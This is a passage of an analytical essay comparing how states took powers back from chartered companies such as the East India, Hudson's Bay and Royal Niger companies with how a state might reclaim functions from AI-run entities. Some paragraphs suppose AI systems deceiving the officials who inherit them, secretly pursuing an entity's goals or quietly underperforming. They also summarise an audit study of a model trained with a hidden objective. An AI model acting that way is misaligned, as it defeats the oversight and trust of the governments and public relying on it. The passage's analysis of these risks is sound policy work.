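A legislature can also act too quickly. In 1933 the House of Representatives passed the banking bill after members heard the only available copy read aloud. That may be acceptable once, in an emergency, but a parliament that regularly approved AI-drafted laws at that speed would leave many of its decisions to whoever controlled the drafting system.

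## How other chartered companies lost their powers

European rulers gave governing powers to dozens of chartered companies, and every one eventually lost them. Debt, scandal and rebellion all played a part in the East India Company's fall, so its case alone can't show which conditions usually matter. Seven other companies and a colony that King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally allow a rough test.

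### The Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could make treaties, build forts and wage war in Asia, and in the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas. War with Britain from 1780 to 1784 ruined it. Knaap and den Heijer (2025) write in *The Empire’s Downfall (1780–1811)* that the war exposed how vulnerable the company had become.

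The company funded itself partly with short-term loans from merchants, who advanced money against its next auction. According to Gaastra's *The Amsterdam Capital Market and the Dutch East India Company*, it owed 18 million guilders of this kind when the war began, including 5.1 million to Amsterdam's exchange bank. Its fleets from Asia did not get through in 1782 and 1783, so it had little to sell. In February 1782 the States of Holland, the province's assembly, let it suspend payments, and after that it could borrow only with a state guarantee. *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (1985) puts its debts in the Netherlands at 91.1 million guilders in 1789–90, even though Holland had given it 21 million in aid in 1788.

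For more than a decade, Holland therefore had the kind of leverage over its company that Britain had in 1773, but did much less with it. In 1786 the authorities added a supervisory department to one of the company's six regional boards. In 1793 they sent commissioners to Asia to look for improvements. One likely reason for this caution is that the same families ran Amsterdam, the bank and the company. Serving or former burgomasters, the city's chief magistrates, always held five or six of the twenty seats on the company's Amsterdam board.

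A French invasion brought down the Dutch government in January 1795. The new regime replaced the Dutch East India Company's directors with a state committee in March 1796 and dissolved the company on 31 December 1799. The state took over the colonies, more than half of which Britain had occupied by then, and debts of well over 100 million guilders. The shareholders got nothing. Britain's Parliament was never as close to the British East India Company as Amsterdam's rulers were to the Dutch one. The Dutch case suggests that close ties to a government can protect even a bankrupt company for as long as that government lasts.

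### The Royal African Company

Charles II chartered the Royal African Company in 1672 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people. The company could seize competitors' ships and judge the seizures in its own courts, with no right of appeal. It lost its monopoly mainly through lawsuits and lobbying, unlike the Dutch company.

In *Parting Companies*, Pettigrew and Van Cleve argue that politics, more than law, explains why this happened to the African company and not to the East India Company, which had similar powers. Both companies had relied on the king's authority to seize ships, and in the 1690s English courts ruled that a royal order did not protect people who did so. But William III needed the East India Company's saltpetre to make gunpowder, and continued to support its monopoly. The company's rivals mostly wanted a share of the profits,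 so once they could buy in, they had good reason to defend the monopoly.

The Royal African Company's rivals wanted open trade, and plantation owners in the American colonies supported them because they wanted more enslaved workers at lower prices. In 1698 Parliament ended the company's monopoly by letting any English trader take part on payment of a 10% duty, which lapsed in 1712. As a result, English ships carried many more people into slavery. The historian William Pettigrew, quoted in Schools History's *Lifting of the Royal African Company monopoly*, finds that English slaving voyages rose from 37 in 1686 to 120 in 1730, while the company's share of the market fell from 86% to 1%.

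By the 1740s the company had little left except its forts, which Parliament subsidised because it feared France would take them. The 1750 act, reproduced in The Statutes Project's *African Company Act*, assigned the forts to a new company of merchants, which could not trade in its own name. The old company kept its charter for another two years while the two companies quarrelled over who could appoint officers. Parliament then bought out the old company, which had asked for £180,000, for about £112,000. The full title of the 1752 law, *An Act for the application of a sum of money therein mentioned*, lists slaves among the company's assets, along with castles and military stores.

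### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company was solvent when it sold its right to govern. Its 1670 charter gave it ownership, government and exclusive trade of Rupert's Land, the area whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. A review in the London Review of Books estimates that by the 1860s its territory covered a twelfth of the world's land but had only about 13,000 white settlers. The company preferred to have few settlers because it made its money from fur. Politicians in London and Canada worried that the United States would move into the territory now that its civil war was over.

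In November 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company signed a deed surrendering "all the rights of government" to the Crown, according to PrimaryDocuments.ca's *Rupert’s Land and North-Western Territory Order (UK)*. The Crown then passed the territory to Canada, which paid the company £300,000 using a loan that Britain guaranteed. The terms in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory* also let the company keep up to 50,000 acres around its trading posts. For fifty years it could claim one-twentieth of any land opened for settlement in the Fertile Belt, the best farmland on the prairies.

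Neither government consulted the people who lived there. At Red River the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, turned back the incoming governor and set up their own government under Louis Riel. Canada delayed the payment until it had reached terms with them. The Manitoba Museum notes that the surrender took effect on 15 July 1870, the same day as the act that made Manitoba a province.

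### The companies of the 1880s

In the 1880s Britain and Germany chartered a new set of companies, largely to claim territory without having to pay for it.

The **Royal Niger Company**, chartered in 1886, governed the lower Niger and set duties that kept competitors out. In January 1895 men from Brass, a trading town that the duties had impoverished, attacked the company's depot at Akassa and killed or captured dozens of its workers. The government held an inquiry but did not revoke the charter. Over the next few years it decided to end the company's rule because French soldiers were occupying land that the company claimed but could not garrison. Britain raised its own force for the region, bought the company out for £865,000 and took over on 1 January 1900.

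The **British South Africa Company** (1889), founded by Cecil Rhodes, survived a much bigger scandal. At the end of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led several hundred of its police into the Transvaal, an independent republic, to support an uprising that did not happen. A London court sent Jameson to prison. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape Colony and left the company's board for a time. Britain took command of the company's police and posted an official to watch its administration, but the company went on governing for another 27 years.

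The British South Africa Company's rule in Rhodesia ended because the company was losing money and settlers wanted self-government. It paid no dividend while it governed. In 1918 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court, held that the unsold land of Southern Rhodesia belonged to the Crown, which removed the company's best hope of recovering its losses. In 1922 the colony's voters, nearly all of them white, chose to govern themselves. Britain took over Southern Rhodesia in 1923 and Northern Rhodesia in 1924. It paid the company £3.75 million and recovered £2 million of that from Southern Rhodesia's new government.

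The **British North Borneo Company** (1881) governed its territory until Japan occupied it in 1942. Fighting in the Second World War left the main towns in ruins. The company could not afford to rebuild them, so it handed the territory to the Crown in July 1946 for about £1.4 million.

The **German New Guinea Company** (1885) needed the state to relieve it of the duty to govern. Disease killed many of its staff and labourers, and the company lost money steadily. In 1889 it persuaded the German government to run the administration. The company resumed control in 1892, then gave it up permanently in 1899. Germany paid it 4 million marks, about £200,000, in ten instalments.

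### Leopold's Congo

Leopold ran the Congo Free State as a business, although it was not a company. In 1885 other governments recognised him personally as its sovereign, so Belgium had no authority over it. His agents forced Congolese people to gather rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and killing those who gathered too little.

A British consul, Roger Casement, documented these abuses in a report published in 1904, and campaigners circulated missionaries' photographs of mutilated people. Leopold appointed a commission to clear his name, but it confirmed much of what Casement had reported. Britain and the United States pressed for change. In August 1908, Leopold's staff spent about eight days burning the colony's archives, and Belgium annexed the Congo that November. Belgium took on 110 million francs of the Congo's debts, promised 45.5 million to finish Leopold's building projects,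 and awarded him another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices.

### Comparing the cases

The time column below counts from the first official inquiry, rescue or restriction to the end of the organisation's rule, except for North Borneo, where it starts with the Japanese surrender. Other starting points would be defensible, and several entries in the other columns depend on judgement. "Force" means force used by the home state against the organisation.

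| Case | Years | Force | Debt or losses | Scandal | Officers punished | Rival states | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 17 | None | Bankrupt | Minor | None | Britain and France | Debts taken over; shareholders got nothing |
| Royal African Company | 54 | None | Insolvent | Complaints about monopoly | Damages only | Fear of France | About £112,000 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 13 | None | None | Minor | None | Fear of the United States | £300,000 and land |
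| Royal Niger Company | 5 | None | None | Akassa, 1895 | None | France | £865,000 and mineral royalties |
| British South Africa Company | 28 | None | Loss-making | Transvaal raid, 1895–96 | Jameson and others jailed | Minor | £3.75 million; kept minerals |
| North Borneo company | 1 | None | Ruined by war | Minor | None | Japan | About £1.4 million |
| New Guinea Company | 10 | None | Loss-making | Minor | None | Minor | 4 million marks and land |
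| Leopold's Congo | 4 | None | Debts, despite rubber profits | Severe | A few junior agents | British and American pressure | 95.5 million francs, plus debts |

Eight cases can't show how much each condition contributed, but they can show that some were unnecessary or insufficient. A company need not be in debt to lose its powers, since the Hudson's Bay and Niger companies were both solvent. A scandal or a convicted officer isn't necessary either, and the two together weren't enough in 1896, when the British South Africa Company had both and kept its charter. Each of the eight companies was in debt, losing money or caught up in a rivalry between states, so none lost its powers through scandal alone.

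The force column is the same for every organisation, so it cannot show how much force mattered. Each organisation had its head office in its home country and could not have fought its government there, so force may have been essential even if it was never used.

Several of these companies also resisted little. The British South Africa, North Borneo and New Guinea companies were spending more on governing than they could recover, and their shareholders were better off taking compensation. "Reclaiming" is a little misleading when the owners wanted to be rid of the powers. The owners of an AI-run firm might make the same choice about a loss-making police contract. But the old companies lost money largely because soldiers and officials were expensive. If software did most of that work, an AI-run entity might govern at a profit and have no reason to sell.

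The East India Company took 85 years to bring under state control, longer than any of these companies. It was also much richer than most of them, and Parliament had fewer earlier examples to learn from.

### War and the growth of the state

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, offer a general explanation in which scandal plays a small part. They argue that seventeenth-century European rulers had too little money and too few officials to run anything across an ocean. Merchant companies could raise capital that investors would leave in place for years, and were often better than states at controlling agents overseas. Chartering companies suited both sides as long as states stayed weak and the companies could defend themselves cheaply.

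From about 1750, European wars spread to Asia and the Americas, and local empires that had sheltered the companies, such as the Mughal empire, broke down. The companies raised bigger armies and taxed more territory to pay for them, but governing the territory cost more than it yielded. Over the nineteenth century, states also became able to govern territory and protect trade themselves. They recruited salaried officials by examination, and their navies suppressed piracy, so merchants had less need for a company's armed protection. When governments tried company rule again in the 1880s, the new companies either closed within a few years or kept operating at a loss.

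An account centred on scandal and law gives the main role to witnesses, campaigners, courts and legislators. The two accounts overlap on the East India Company, because Phillips and Sharman accept that scandals such as the Bengal famine led the state to intervene, but they differ more clearly on other cases. Scandal can't explain why the Hudson's Bay Company gave up a twelfth of the world's land, whereas fear of the United States does. Nor can scandal explain why Rhodes's company survived the Transvaal raid, which is less puzzling if Britain was content for someone else to pay for Rhodesia.

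Two cases fit Phillips and Sharman's account less well. Belgium had no colonial service and many of its politicians did not want the Congo, so it does not seem to have annexed the territory because it no longer needed a middleman. The Royal African Company lost its monopoly between the 1690s and 1712, well before the period in which they think states overtook companies. It is a reasonable test from outside their sample, since they draw their evidence from the East India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company and the two big Dutch companies.

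Neither account covers the people the companies governed in much detail. Riel's followers delayed the transfer of Rupert's Land and won a province, and Rhodesia's white settlers voted on what would replace company rule. In most of the other cases, the local population had no say.

Ideas about company rule also changed, though Phillips and Sharman's article says that company-states became unworkable rather than unthinkable. Their book of the same year, *Outsourcing Empire*, seems to give beliefs more weight. According to Connections, a history review site, the book argues that British economists came to draw a sharper line between government and the market. Critics then used that line to argue that the East India Company's trade belonged to private merchants and its governing powers to the state. By the 1880s, company rule was disliked enough to provoke petty slights. The London Review of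 Books describes a former vice-admiral who ran German New Guinea for a chartered company and was deeply offended when naval officers would not salute him.

If Phillips and Sharman are mostly right, a state takes powers back once it can do the job itself and a foreign rival makes delay dangerous. The first condition could fail for AI-run entities, because a government that had handed its ports or tax offices to one might lose the skill to run them while the entity improved. Rivalry could also help the entity keep its powers. Britain and Germany chartered companies in the 1880s partly because of foreign rivalry, which was also a reason Britain later bought out the Niger company. A government competing with another country over AI might prefer to protect its most capable firms.

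A reviewer in the London Review of Books also doubts that states have won as completely as the book claims. Phillips and Sharman observe that no company now has its own aircraft carriers or armoured divisions. The reviewer replies that a modern company-state would not need them if it had the technology to subvert other people's, and suggests the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei as a candidate. The reviewer gives no evidence that Huawei has used its equipment this way for its own purposes. Forethought's warning about hacked weapons rests on the same idea.

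### What the companies kept

Several companies did better after they stopped governing. The British South Africa Company kept its mineral rights in both Rhodesias. Southern Rhodesia bought back the rights in its territory for £2 million in 1933. In Northern Rhodesia, large copper mines opened soon after the company's rule ended, and the company collected a royalty on their output for about forty years. Under pressure from the colony's legislature, it agreed in 1950 to hand over a fifth of the royalties and to give up the rights in 1986. It instead surrendered them in October 1964, just before the colony became independent as Zambia, for £4 million, half from Britain and half from Zambia.

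The Hudson's Bay Company sold its one-twentieth of the Fertile Belt, about 7 million acres, to settlers over several decades. *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?* notes that the company also stayed in the region as a trader. Phillips and Sharman wrote in 2020 that the company still existed, but its last department stores closed in 2025. The Niger company received half the royalties on minerals from a large part of northern Nigeria for 99 years, and its successor was still the country's largest trading firm in the late 1940s. The New Guinea Company kept its land, planted coconuts and finally began to make money.

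These governments took back the power to tax, judge and police, but let the companies keep much of their economic power. They often accepted this to get a quick and peaceful settlement. A similar settlement with an AI-run entity would be worse for a government, because the entity could give up every official function and still keep the customers who depended on it.

The Royal African Company, the main exception, lost its market before its charter because Parliament let competitors in. A state that wants to reduce an AI-run entity's economic power might therefore achieve more by opening its market to competitors than by buying back its official powers. But competition can make a harmful business grow, as it did the slave trade, so this works only if the public wants more of the business.

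### Companies that depended on a home state

All seven companies needed their home states from the beginning. They got their charters, raised most of their capital and kept their directors there. Rhodes's company raised millions from private shareholders, so Connections goes too far when it describes the companies of the late nineteenth century as entirely dependent on the state for money. But those shareholders were mostly in Britain and would not have invested without the Crown's backing.

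This dependence partly results from how historians choose their cases. Phillips and Sharman define a company-state as an organisation with a charter from a ruler or legislature, so their study excludes anything that governed without one. A company that broke away completely from its home state would also tend to be left out, because historians would write about it as a new country.

The Massachusetts Bay Company came close to escaping the Crown's control. Charles I chartered it in 1629 as an ordinary trading company with a grant of land in New England. The charter did not say where the company had to meet, and in 1630 the company's leaders sailed to Massachusetts and took the charter with them. The company's general meeting became the colony's legislature. When the king's lawyers attacked the charter in court in 1635, the officers they needed to reach were in Boston. The Privy Council ordered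 the colony to send the charter back, but the colony made excuses and strengthened its fort. England then fell into civil war, and the Crown did not get the charter annulled until 1684. Five years later the colonists overthrew the governor the king had sent to replace their own, though they accepted a new royal charter in 1691.

Even the Massachusetts company was not fully independent, because it still needed English trade and, at times, English protection. But it shows how much the outcomes in the other cases depended on the location of the head office. A human-owned AI-run firm whose owners live in the state that wants to restrain it is in much the same position as the companies in the table. The Massachusetts settlers had to move a thousand people across the Atlantic, but an ownerless entity could leave its home state by changing its place of registration and renting computers abroad.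 An unregistered system would have no charter to annul and no home state to leave, and none of the eight cases resembles that.

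## Whether the state can run what it takes back

When the Crown took over the government of India on 1 November 1858, most of the Company's tax collectors and judges stayed in their jobs, so Britain did not have to build a new administration. A state that takes powers back from an AI-run entity may find it much harder to keep the work going.

### The handover of 1858

The Government of India Act declared that anyone who held a post under the Company in India now held it under the Crown. Fewer than a thousand senior British officials were in charge, while Indian clerks, police and revenue officers did most of the daily work. District offices kept the Company's land records, so collectors still knew what each landholder owed. Belgium had a worse start in the Congo fifty years later because Leopold's staff had burned the archives.

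When the British government took over the East India Company's rule of India in 1858, ministers already knew the work. Since 1784 their board had read the directors' letters to India and changed the ones it disliked. The board's last president, Lord Stanley, became secretary of state for India, and the directors chose seven of the fifteen members of his advisory council. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who ran the office that drafted much of the Company's correspondence, had written its petition against the takeover. He turned down a seat on the council and retired, but colleagues who had done the same work for years stayed.

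Less of the army carried over to the Crown. The Bengal Army had 135,000 Indian soldiers in 1857, according to the National Army Museum, and most of their regiments rebelled that year or were disarmed. The Company's other two armies, in Madras and Bombay, mostly kept serving under the Crown.

### The White Mutiny

The Company also had about 15,000 European soldiers. Brereton writes in *The White Mutiny* that the transfer required them to give their allegiance to the Queen. The act preserved their pay and conditions, and ministers saw no need to ask for their consent. Many of the men disagreed. They had enlisted with the Company, and they expected either a discharge or, if they were to serve the Queen, the bounty that her army paid to new recruits.

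In May 1859 soldiers at Meerut began to protest, and men at other stations refused duty. The government's lawyers had advised that the soldiers had no right to leave, but two years after the rebellion the government could not risk a fight with its own European troops. In June it offered them a discharge and free passage home, and about 10,000 accepted. The government took until 1861 to merge the remaining units into the British Army, and trouble continued in places during the merger. In November 1860 a firing squad shot a private of the 5th Bengal European Regiment, and the government disbanded the regiment.

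Britain therefore lost about two thirds of these soldiers over a change that did not cut their pay. It could spare them because it had sent tens of thousands of the Crown's own troops to India to suppress the rebellion. The episode suggests that a state can reclaim a function only if the people who perform it are willing to work for the state, or if the state can replace them before the function breaks down. In either case, the state also needs the records.

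### What a state could take from an AI-run entity

In an AI-run entity, software would do much of the work that officials did in India, so the condition applies to the software as well as to any remaining staff.

| What the state needs | How it could get it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the files | The entity may have encrypted them |
| Computers | Seize or rent them | They may be abroad |
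| Data and logs | Copy them | People may be unable to interpret them |
| Contracts | Transfer them by statute | Foreign suppliers may refuse to deal with the state |
| Engineers | Offer them jobs | They may resign or join a competitor |
| The system's cooperation | Test and retrain the model | It may keep pursuing the entity's goals |

Copying the model is the easy part of taking over an AI-run entity. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

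Engineers can refuse to transfer to the state, as the Company's soldiers did. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees had job offers and valuable shares to protect, so their motives were partly financial, but a government that took over an AI company could face the same threat. Unlike Britain in 1859, it might have no comparable staff to replace them.

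An AI-run entity might employ only a handful of engineers, or none if AI systems had written and maintained most of its software. Nobody could then organise a walkout, but the state might have to rely on the AI systems to explain how everything worked. If the entity had trained them to protect its interests, their explanations could mislead the state. They might also do their jobs competently while continuing to steer public contracts to the entity's partners.

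Some evidence suggests that outsiders could discover such a goal with enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A state would therefore want the training data as well as a working model. The result is encouraging, but the teams were looking for a problem in a single model built for the exercise, and a more capable system might be better at concealing its goals.

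### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to stop using Anthropic's models. It had to keep military work going without them, so the dispute is useful evidence about how long it takes to replace an AI supplier, even though the department was not trying to take over the company.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

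On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave agencies such as the department six months to phase them out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. On 5 March the department told its offices to remove the products within 180 days.

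The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said replacing Claude would take more than a month even to begin, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, head of a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, a department that met its six-month deadline would have gone another 6 to 12 months without a certified replacement.

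The Department of Defense took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline, the department said that it had stopped using the products.

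Accounts of the last few months conflict. Michael said Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved to other models months before September. But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran the week before the announcement (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Michael had a reason to make the change sound smooth. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have had incomplete information.

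Much of the work of replacing Claude lay outside the model itself. Military Times reports that Maven relied on prompts and workflows that its supplier, Palantir, had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff also delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to end and Claude to return. The quality of the replacements is hard to judge from outside. In March, a contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. In September, however, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT.

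The department had two advantages that a state might lack with an AI-run entity. Other companies were already selling similar models, and the department's copies of Claude kept working. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what the military asked it. But those copies could not improve, because each new version of Claude is a newly trained model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) points out that the department needs military AI systems it can modify and upgrade. A seized copy could keep a service running for a while, but the state would eventually need people who could train a new model to replace it.

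### Restrictions inside a model

The lawsuits were partly about what a supplier leaves in a model after delivery. Michael complained that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority saw training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive.

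By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military's version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control of training and its ability, in theory, to supply updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

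Whoever wins, a state that takes over a model will also inherit the choices its developer made in training. Refusals are probably easier to deal with, because officials notice them and engineers can often train them away. A system that quietly did a task badly would be harder to catch, though nothing in the district court's account suggests that Claude did this.

### When the public depends on one supplier

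Civilian services can depend on one supplier too. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform, which hospitals use to schedule operations and plan discharges. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. The NHS controls the data, but Palantir owns the underlying software. A government that wanted to run the platform without Palantir would have to replace that software while hospitals were still using it.

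Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic functions, and cites a Palantir executive's stated aim in 2021 of becoming "the US government's central operating system". Veitch also makes the stronger claim that the power of autonomous AI is already beginning to escape the law altogether. The Pentagon dispute is some evidence against the stronger claim, since the department did remove a deeply embedded system, but it supports the warning that such systems are hard to withdraw.

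The public notices quickly when a widely used supplier fails. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of a day, including several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority. Voters would probably tolerate a day of such disruption, but a government that expected months of it after taking over an AI-run entity would have a strong reason to leave the entity in place.

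People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so much that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI said that only about one user in a thousand was still choosing GPT-4o each day when it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Strong attachment may therefore be confined to a small group once people have tried an alternative. The public can also side with a company against the state. The Hans India reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart after the Pentagon's action.

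### Whether people could still do the work

When the Pentagon's staff lost access to Claude, some of them went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel, an official told Military Times. They could do this because the military had used Claude for only about two years, whereas after twenty years few people might remember how.

Skills may weaken much sooner than that. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

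Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of a fifth in such a short time is worrying. But the clinics did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI, and differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. The study also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

A government would also lose the staff who knew how to do the work. If an office automated its work completely and a tenth of the remaining original staff left each year, only about 35% of the original staff would be there after ten years, and none would have practised the work in that time. The office could slow the loss of skill by having people do some of the work by hand, but it would give up part of the saving that made automation attractive.

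### Why software might be easier to take over

AI-run entities may be easier to take over than all this suggests. The Crown needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and it still lost most of the Company's European soldiers, who had asked for a bounty or passage home. A state would not have to negotiate such terms with a copied model. It could run as many copies as its computers allow. It could also test a replacement on the same cases as the old system before switching over, which Britain could not do with a new government of India.

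This seems right for a well-documented system that does a limited job, such as processing tax returns, especially when competitors sell something similar. It is less convincing when one system runs a whole organisation, because the state would be copying the entity's management as well as its tax officers, and an uncooperative manager could undermine every department. A replacement that matched the old system on past cases might also fail on new ones, and officials who no longer understood the work might not notice the failures.

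If an AI-run firm has human owners, they can help the state run it by handing over passwords, training data and contracts, and courts can punish them if they refuse. In an ownerless entity, the AI manager may have the only record of where these are kept, so the state might need the manager's cooperation to begin replacing it. A government would usually want to stop an unregistered system, but if the public had come to rely on its service, officials would need to find a usable copy before shutting down the last one.

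## Paying the owners

The East India Company lost its trade in 1833 and the government of India in 1858, but its shareholders' dividend did not fall either time. Parliament had guaranteed the dividend at Indian taxpayers' expense.

### The settlement of 1833

The charter act of 1833 required the Company to close its business and give up its commercial property. In return, as Ilbert's *The Government of India* explains, shareholders would receive 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, paid from India's revenues. Parliament could buy them out after forty years at £200 for every £100 of stock. It did so through the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*, which also let the government offer shareholders other securities instead of cash.

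| Payment to shareholders | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend | 10.5% of £6 million | £630,000 |
| Dividends from 1834 to 1874 | 40 × £630,000 | £25.2 million |
| Final redemption | 2 × £6 million | £12 million |
| Total | | £37.2 million |

The Company had already been paying about this much. Accounts in British History Online's *Affairs of the East India Company* show dividends of £630,701 in one year before the settlement. The shareholders gained security, because their income no longer depended on selling tea.

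The act also put £2 million of the Company's money into a security fund, which was supposed to grow at compound interest to £12 million. To do that in forty years, it had to earn about 4.6% a year. The directors had asked for about £3 million, which would have needed only 3.5%, close to what British government stock then paid, but ministers refused. At 3.5%, £2 million would grow to about £7.9 million in forty years.

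The fund probably fell short. According to Hansard, the Duke of Argyll told the Lords in 1873 that redemption would save India £450,000 a year, although it ended a dividend of £630,000 a year. The £180,000 difference is what India would have paid in annual interest on a £4.5 million loan at 4%. On the day ministers introduced the redemption bill, the Commons also agreed to let India's government borrow up to £8 million in Britain, though the resolution in Hansard doesn't mention the shareholders.

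### Who bore the cost

If India did borrow £4.5 million, its taxpayers paid nearly £30 million over the forty years. The dividend alone took about 4% of India's net revenue each year, based on the £14.8 million to £18.2 million in earlier accounts from British History Online. India's government received the Company's remaining commercial property in exchange, so the £30 million was not all loss, but nobody asked Indians whether they agreed to the exchange.

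The 1858 act also charged the Company's debts to Indian revenues. *The Economic History of India in the Victorian Age* (Dutt, 1904) puts these debts at £70 million and argues that India owed nothing, because the Company had already drawn an unjust "tribute" of more than £150 million. The balance depends on how much of that money one counts as payment for real services, such as military stores. Dutt's point about who should pay doesn't depend on the exact figure, since the Company had also charged India for wars in Afghanistan and China.

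Parliament could have used British money, as it did to compensate slave owners. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, which abolished slavery in most of the empire, became law on 28 August 1833, the same day as the charter act. It charged the £20 million compensation for slave owners to the British Exchequer, and the formerly enslaved people received none of it. In both cases Parliament compensated the owners and not the people they had exploited.

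### What compensation achieved

The shareholders spent seven days debating the government's terms in April 1833. They rejected an amendment against making the people of India pay the annuity. A very large majority then voted to accept the terms with some changes, several of which ministers granted.

Before the settlement, shareholders had good reason to oppose almost any reform of the Company. Afterwards, they were creditors of the Indian government and mainly needed it to stay solvent. The directors petitioned against the transfer of 1858, but it cost the shareholders nothing. They had won the right to demand early redemption if the Company lost its territories, but had little reason to use it, because a dividend of £10.50 on a redemption price of £200 was a return of 5.25%, well above the yield on British government stock. Hansard records that by 1873 the shareholders were arguing about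 details, such as the plan to transfer the security fund to the government before they were paid.

The obvious objection is that the settlement rewarded misrule, because its price did not depend on how the Company had acquired its revenue or treated the people who paid it. The settlement could also encourage other owners to let a company accumulate power if they expect a government to buy that power from them later.

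There is a reasonable argument for paying the shareholders, since the Company's friends in Parliament might otherwise have delayed reform for years, and Indians would have suffered from the delay. But that argument doesn't justify making India pay, because British taxpayers could have paid for the same cooperation.

### What a leading AI firm would cost

AI-run firms are still too small to provide a useful price, so human-run AI developers are the best available guide. The 5% stake in OpenAI discussed in mid-2026 was worth nearly $43 billion, implying a value of about $860 billion for the whole company. The table compares this with the Company's £12 million redemption price. All the revenue figures except India's are rounded estimates.

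| Company and date | Price | Annual revenue of the state | Price as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1833 | £12 million | Britain: £50 million | 24% |
| East India Company, 1833 | £12 million | India, net: £14.8–18.2 million | 66–81% |
| East India Company, 1858 | £12 million | Britain: £67 million | 18% |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | $860 billion | US federal government: $5.2 trillion | 17% |
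| OpenAI, mid-2026 | $860 billion | Britain: $1.6 trillion | 54% |

OpenAI would therefore have cost about as much, relative to its home government's revenue, as the Company did in 1858. If the US government borrowed the money at 4.5%, the interest would be about $39 billion a year, less than 1% of federal revenue. That is affordable for one firm, but much less so if the government had to buy several or if valuations doubled while it was deciding. A smaller state such as Argentina does not have this option, because the price is more than its annual economic output.

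These comparisons are rough because neither figure is exactly a purchase price. The Company's shareholders also had forty years of dividends to come, which made the settlement worth about £16.5 million in 1833 at an interest rate of 3.5%. OpenAI's valuation is based on what investors paid for a small stake, and owners asked to sell everything would probably want more. But much of the valuation depends on profits that investors hope to see years from now, which might never arrive under state ownership.

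Compensation could also lead staff to leave. The Company's shareholders did not run India, so paying them took nobody away from their work. Many engineers at AI developers hold shares, and a cash buyout would remove much of their reason to stay. A government might do better to pay them in instalments while they kept working.

### Seizure and regulation in American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally award what the owner could have sold the property for, not what it is worth to the government. The president also needs legal authority to take a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no legal authority to seize the country's steel mills.

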